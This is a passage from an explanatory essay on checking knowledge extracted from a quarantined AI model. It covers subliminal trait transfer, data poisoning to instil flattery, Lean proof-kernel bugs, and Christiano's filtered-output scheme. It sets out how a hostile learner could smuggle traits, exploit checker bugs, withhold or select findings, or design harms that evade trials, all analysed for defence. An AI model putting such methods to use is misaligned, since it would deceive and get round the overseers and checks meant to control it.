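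*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in eight new kinds of training data, but the transmission was just as uneven. Through summaries of text, a preference for whales passed nearly 100 percent of the time, while a preference for giraffes never did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits also pass between models in clusters, so a test for a single trait could miss others that a student has learned.

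Much of the code seems to be arbitrary and specific to the particular network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student made transmission stronger. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained a model on lists of random numbers and estimated which numbers pushed it toward naming a chosen animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss based on those estimates, which changed the animal the copy named as its favorite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between those trained with the same recipe from different random starts.

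### Crossing to a different model

Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small language models and counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical increase in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
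| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the weakest of these effects, seen with different starting weights and data order, produced 5,010 successful runs, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually much smaller without one. Some of the strongest results between different models also came after training so long that the students had become worse at ordinary language.

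A model's ancestry can be hard to establish. Tang and colleagues found that some published models shared starting weights when they were supposed to have different ones, so they had to train their own. The institute could also be misled about a model's ancestry if it relied on the supplier's description.

In other experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from that teacher than from one built on its own base model. But this channel is less hidden than a list of numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear." In a version limited to the teacher's most likely words, almost nothing passed from a smaller model to a larger one once the researchers removed animal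 names.

Even in number lists, part of the message can be fairly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transmission in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another. In Cachin's terms, the relative entropy between the biased and unbiased lists is above zero. An inspector with lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher could notice the difference, but couldn't tell from the frequencies alone that the biased lists had anything to do with bears.

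Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary sentences than through numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different architectures through natural language. A filter can also miss more in sentences than in numbers. For example, a teacher model that prefers owls might write about forests at night without using the word "owl."

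Text can also carry a trait when the teacher didn't write it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers measured how much more a model favored the preferred answer over the rejected one when given a secret instruction, such as one to flatter users, and selected pairs for training sets on this measure. Different student models trained on the selected pairs became more flattering than students trained on a random selection. An outsider could use the same method to poison data.

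### How extraction could carry a trait out of quarantine

The institute could accidentally create good conditions for subliminal learning. Suppose it seals a language model trained on medical papers and reads it with an activation oracle. Because the oracle began as a copy of the learner, it may have the learner's traits. The oracle writes 10,000 descriptions of what the learner knows, and the institute trains next year's assistant on them, starting from the same base model. The assistant isn't sealed, so a trait that could do nothing in the learner could now affect the advice the assistant gives doctors.

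The trait would pass because the two models have similar weights, whatever the assistant later did with it, so this would not be steering. A learner with its own aim would also have to foresee that people would train a related model on the extracted material, and get the right patterns into that material. It wouldn't have to agree on a code with the other model, because their similar weights already provide one.

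It is hard to say how much damage this could do, because most of the studies tested preferences for animals. If Blank and colleagues are right, a false belief about one protein would pass only if a single fixed change to the activations could produce it. Traits also don't seem to grow stronger easily when models train one another in a chain. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that seven traits mostly faded or held steady over generations, and that in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

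The institute could lower the risk by building the assistant from an unrelated model and keeping the learner's raw probabilities out of the assistant's training. It could also give the extracted material only to people. Checking the text for suspicious words would reduce the risk much less, because the number lists in these studies contained no words.

How much a learner could hide also depends heavily on the format of what the institute extracts. The blood-cell program that Kendiukhov extracted from scGPT included 17.5 megabytes of copied weights, or 140 million bits, which is more than anyone can read through. Goodfire's Alzheimer's formula uses only 11 measurements. If someone fits the weights of such a formula directly to patients' diagnoses, none of the learner's own numbers remain in it. Rounding the protein scores would remove a message hidden in their last digits, as JPEG compression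 erased the photograph from the map. Neither step would correct a bad choice of measurements or a false marker at the top of the list.

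## Checking extracted knowledge without trusting its source

Scientists can test a disease marker on blood from new patients, with some remaining chance of error, and the result doesn't depend on what kind of learner found the marker. Other claims can be easier or harder to check. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. It can also check that a program meets a written specification, although people have to write the right specification. A claim about society, such as what a treaty would do over 20 years, may get only one test, and the result arrives after people have acted on the claim.

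### Proofs that nobody has understood

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so probably no efficient program can do it. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years toward a proof of the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. It relies on a recursive construction so bizarre that she compared it to the work of aliens.

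Mathematicians can still be confident that the conjecture is true, because OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explains that the proof may come from an untrusted source, because a small trusted program, the kernel, accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

AI proofs checked in Lean have a good record so far. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such proofs, points out that none of the three came with Lean code. In November, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson's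 *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, although several without one had failed.

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them to prove something false, but he saw no sign that this was happening.

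### What a proof checker leaves to people

The kernel checks the formal statement it receives, which may not mean what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement.

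A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made one in a Lean version of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with a subtraction of this kind. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upward, although 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested. All six kernel checks accepted the proof.

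A careful reader could spot that trick, but some statements are too long for anyone to read casually. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the list. Lean code also doesn't always prove the result that readers associate with it. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

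The written explanation can also differ from the proof that the kernel checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have trusted the faulty argument.

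Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five. The theorem is still proved, but mathematicians will look for new ideas in the paper, and Lean hasn't checked the paper's own argument.

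Another AI result, about the six-dimensional sphere, has the same gap. In *Transformation*, Kakaes quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid as saying that a formal proof is making mathematicians confident of the statement, but that the work of connecting the formal proof to the written one has just begun. Ordinary publication doesn't guarantee correctness either, since mathematicians now think that an influential 1996 paper claiming the opposite is wrong.

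The kernel also does not affect which theorems people see. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and OpenAI published results on 372. The model probably failed on most of the others, but whoever decides which results to publish can influence what mathematicians work on next without publishing anything false. Even a rumor can affect what they work on. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard that an AI proof might be coming.

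### Programs and their specifications

Lean can check programs as well as theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro, who proposed turning learned knowledge into verified code, wanted AI never to write the checker. But *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new proof-checking kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The older official kernel checked the consistency proof, so people don't have to trust Claude, but they still have to trust the official kernel, the set theory that the proof assumes, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program.

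"Consistent" here means that con-leche never accepts a set of statements that contradict one another. A kernel that rejected everything would also meet that specification. People had to run con-leche to learn that it is useful, and it checks Lean's whole 2.5-million-line mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Other specifications leave similar gaps. L4YAML's *Zero-Axiom Policy* states that every function in the program comes with a proof that it eventually finishes, but a function can finish and still give the wrong answer.

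Checking a quarantined learner's work may also involve running untrusted code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. A Lean file can contain code that runs while the computer builds the proof, and hostile code could take over the machine. So when Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran it in a sandbox. His own computer ran out of memory, and he finished on a much larger machine that Anthropic provided.

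The manual's strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. People themselves write the statement to be proved. The tool builds the untrusted proof inside a sandbox, exports only the finished proof, and checks outside the sandbox that it proves exactly that statement. An institute that extracted a proof from a sealed learner would want this procedure, because otherwise checking the proof could break the quarantine.

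### Releasing only what passes a test

Paul Christiano proposed a stricter arrangement in 2010 for an AI that might be hostile. The AI would run under homomorphic encryption, as in Byrnes's later bunker, so that its computation had no detectable effect on the outside world. An automatic test inside the same encrypted box would check the AI's output, and people would decrypt only output that passed.

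Christiano wanted the test to certify that a newly designed AI was safe, which nobody knows how to do. But the box would also work for any other problem whose answers a program can check. The AI can supply or withhold the answer if only one is correct, and if several are, it can also influence people by choosing which one to give.

A proof leaves plenty of room for such choices. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano notes that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also contain a threat or a trick aimed at its readers. His solution was to let people learn only whether the AI had found a proof of a certain form. Suppose the shortest proof, written in binary, is 1011. People ask fresh copies of the AI for proofs of length 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the filter reports "no" for the first three and "yes" for the fourth. They then ask for a proof of length 4 that starts with 0.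 The filter reports "no," so the proof must start with 1. They ask the same question for the starting digits 10 (yes), 100 (no) and 1010 (no), which leaves 1011.

The AI can't fake a "yes," because the filter requires a real proof. If every copy is honest, people get the shortest proof, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short, so the AI can't choose which one they get. A more efficient version would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

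But a copy can fake a "no" by holding back a proof it has found. Christiano planned to punish copies that failed to find one. Commenters objected that a copy might accept the punishment if its silence led people to a longer proof that helped AIs escape later. Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme doesn't work at all.

Part of the idea can still help with a sealed learner. If the institute extracted a proof of a theorem it had chosen, it could run the kernel on the proof and let people see only whether the kernel accepted it. Nothing hidden in the proof could then affect a reader, although mathematicians would learn only that the theorem was true, not why.

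### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can't reliably check the safety of any AI output powerful enough to save the world. Such an output has its effects through the real world, which people understand only in part, so they can't tell by inspecting it whether those effects will be good. They could foresee everything a plan would do only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing a correct design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who couldn't work out from it why the air comes out cold because that depends on physics they don't know.

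The Unique Games proof is a counterexample to part of this. Moshkovitz couldn't follow the paper, but the kernel could check the Lean proof line by line. So people can verify some things that are far beyond what they could have produced or can yet understand.

However, the kernel checks whether a theorem is true, while Yudkowsky is concerned with what happens when people use an output. OpenAI's results include a faster way to multiply matrices, which is much of the work in training neural networks. If the method were practical, it could make powerful AI cheaper to build. The proof establishes how many steps the method takes, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether cheaper AI would be good.

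People can also test things they don't understand by trying them. Someone in the thirteenth century who managed to build the air conditioner would soon feel that it worked, but they wouldn't discover that some of the gases used in such machines damage the ozone layer.

A drug trial has the same strength and the same weakness. Suppose the institute extracts the design of a molecule that should slow the disease, and tests it on 1,000 people for two years. The trial can show whether the drug works without anyone knowing how. A serious side effect that strikes 1 person in 100 will almost certainly appear. One that strikes 1 in 10,000 has a probability of

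1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

of appearing even once, and harm that takes 15 years to develop won't appear at all. An ordinary molecule may have such effects by chance. A hostile designer who knew how trials work could choose a molecule *because* its harm fell outside them. So the trial is equally good evidence from any source that the drug slows the disease, but weaker evidence that a drug from a hostile source is safe. Doctors can reduce the danger by treating 10,000 people before they treat millions, and by continuing to look for harm.

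A disease marker is easier to test than a drug because the claim about it is narrow and people can test it without giving anyone a treatment. But the claim has to be explicit. Gao and colleagues note that people can test knowledge against new data more easily when it is written down separately from the model than when it exists only in a network's weights. The institute would also have to allow for chance results. If it tested 64 proteins unrelated to the disease and accepted any result that chance would produce no more than 5 percent of the time, about three would pass. Retesting those proteins on a second set of new patients by the same standard would reduce the expected number to 0.16.

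Suppose a learner trained on historical records yields the claim that a certain treaty would prevent wars over the next 50 years. Nobody can run a randomized trial of the treaty, because there is only one world to try it in. Governments will react to the prediction, and by the time anyone knows whether it was right, it will be too late to choose differently. Historians can check each fact behind the claim, but the most important fact could be missing even if all the others are true. Some policies, unlike a treaty, can be tried in randomly chosen towns, but a policy that works in ten towns may fail when a whole country adopts it.

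Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong for the treaty and partly right about the drug. It applies to a theorem only when people act on the result. He would probably answer that outputs people can check are too weak to save the world, but a reliable blood test would be worth having even if that is true.

### Several learners and several tools

Where a direct test is slow or impossible, the institute can compare what it extracts from several learners. Suppose each learner has a 10 percent chance of classifying a certain false marker as real. If their faults are independent, the chance that three learners all do so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

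Now suppose the learners share their blood samples, and there is a 5 percent chance that a freezer failure makes the marker look real to all of them. Each learner's total risk is still 10 percent, so when the freezer is fine, each has about a 5.3 percent chance of making the mistake independently. For three learners, the chance that all of them endorse the marker is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

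| Learners that agree | Independent faults | Shared samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

With shared samples, the third learner adds almost nothing, and no number of learners can bring the risk below 5 percent.

Baxter and Germani (2026) argue in *Foundational values for foundation models* that when several independent medical imaging models give the same explanation for the same kind of patient, that explanation is more likely to reflect the disease. But they also note that most foundation models, the large general models that researchers adapt for particular tasks, come from a single center that trained them on a single dataset. If ten hospitals adapted the same foundation model, their agreement might look like ten independent opinions but provide little more evidence than one. Different architectures don't guarantee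 independence either, since the same ring-of-stones tactic worked against all of the Go programs.

Redundancy offers even less protection when someone is searching for flaws in the checkers. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The Lean kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A recent but superseded version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in a different programming language, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the Lean kernel failed to inspect an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought this was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

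A prover that knows the bugs in both kernels can write a faulty proof that passes both every time. If each kernel instead wrongly accepted one in a million faulty proofs at random, both would accept the same faulty proof only about once in a trillion. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmer had copied the relevant part of the official kernel's design.

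The developers fixed the bug within about an hour of the report, and Lean now comes with several more kernels and a command that runs them all. Two of them use the same algorithm but different compilers, because once someone has proved an algorithm consistent, the most likely remaining fault is a compiler error. The institute could likewise choose checks that vary whatever is most likely to be wrong. Samples from other hospitals would guard against the freezer failure, and a second network of a different kind would guard against a weakness in the first.

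Using several extraction tools would help only with errors in the tools. If three tools agree, especially if they were invented after training ended, that is good evidence about what the network relies on, but it doesn't make it any more likely that the freezer worked.

The institute can also treat the finding as a hint and go back to the raw records. Its scientists would calculate how well the protein alone predicts the disease, much as Goodfire did with fragment length. If the protein does predict it, the finding isn't an artifact of the learner or the tool. But the same spoiled samples would distort this calculation too, so the scientists would still need new blood samples.

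### Looking for what was left out

All of these checks test whether a statement is true, so even many of them wouldn't expose a learner that steered people by choosing which true findings to report.

People can limit such selection by choosing the question first. Mathematicians had stated the Unique Games Conjecture long before the model worked on it, so the model had no influence over the theorem's statement. The institute could do the same by ignoring the learner's ranking and using fresh blood to test every substance it measured. But if there were 3,000 substances, this would defeat the purpose of using a learner, which is to narrow them to perhaps 64.

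A cheaper option is to test a random sample of the substances that the learner left out. Suppose 32 of the other 2,936 are real markers. Testing 100 would have about a 67 percent chance of including at least one real marker, and testing 300 would have a 97 percent chance. Finding one would show that the list was incomplete, but it wouldn't prove that the learner had hidden the marker, since the learner might have missed it or relied on a similar protein.

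Random checks work much less well when the knowledge is more complicated. If the disease shows up only in combinations of two substances, there are about 4.5 million pairs to consider. If 32 of those pairs are real, a test of 300 random pairs would have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding one.
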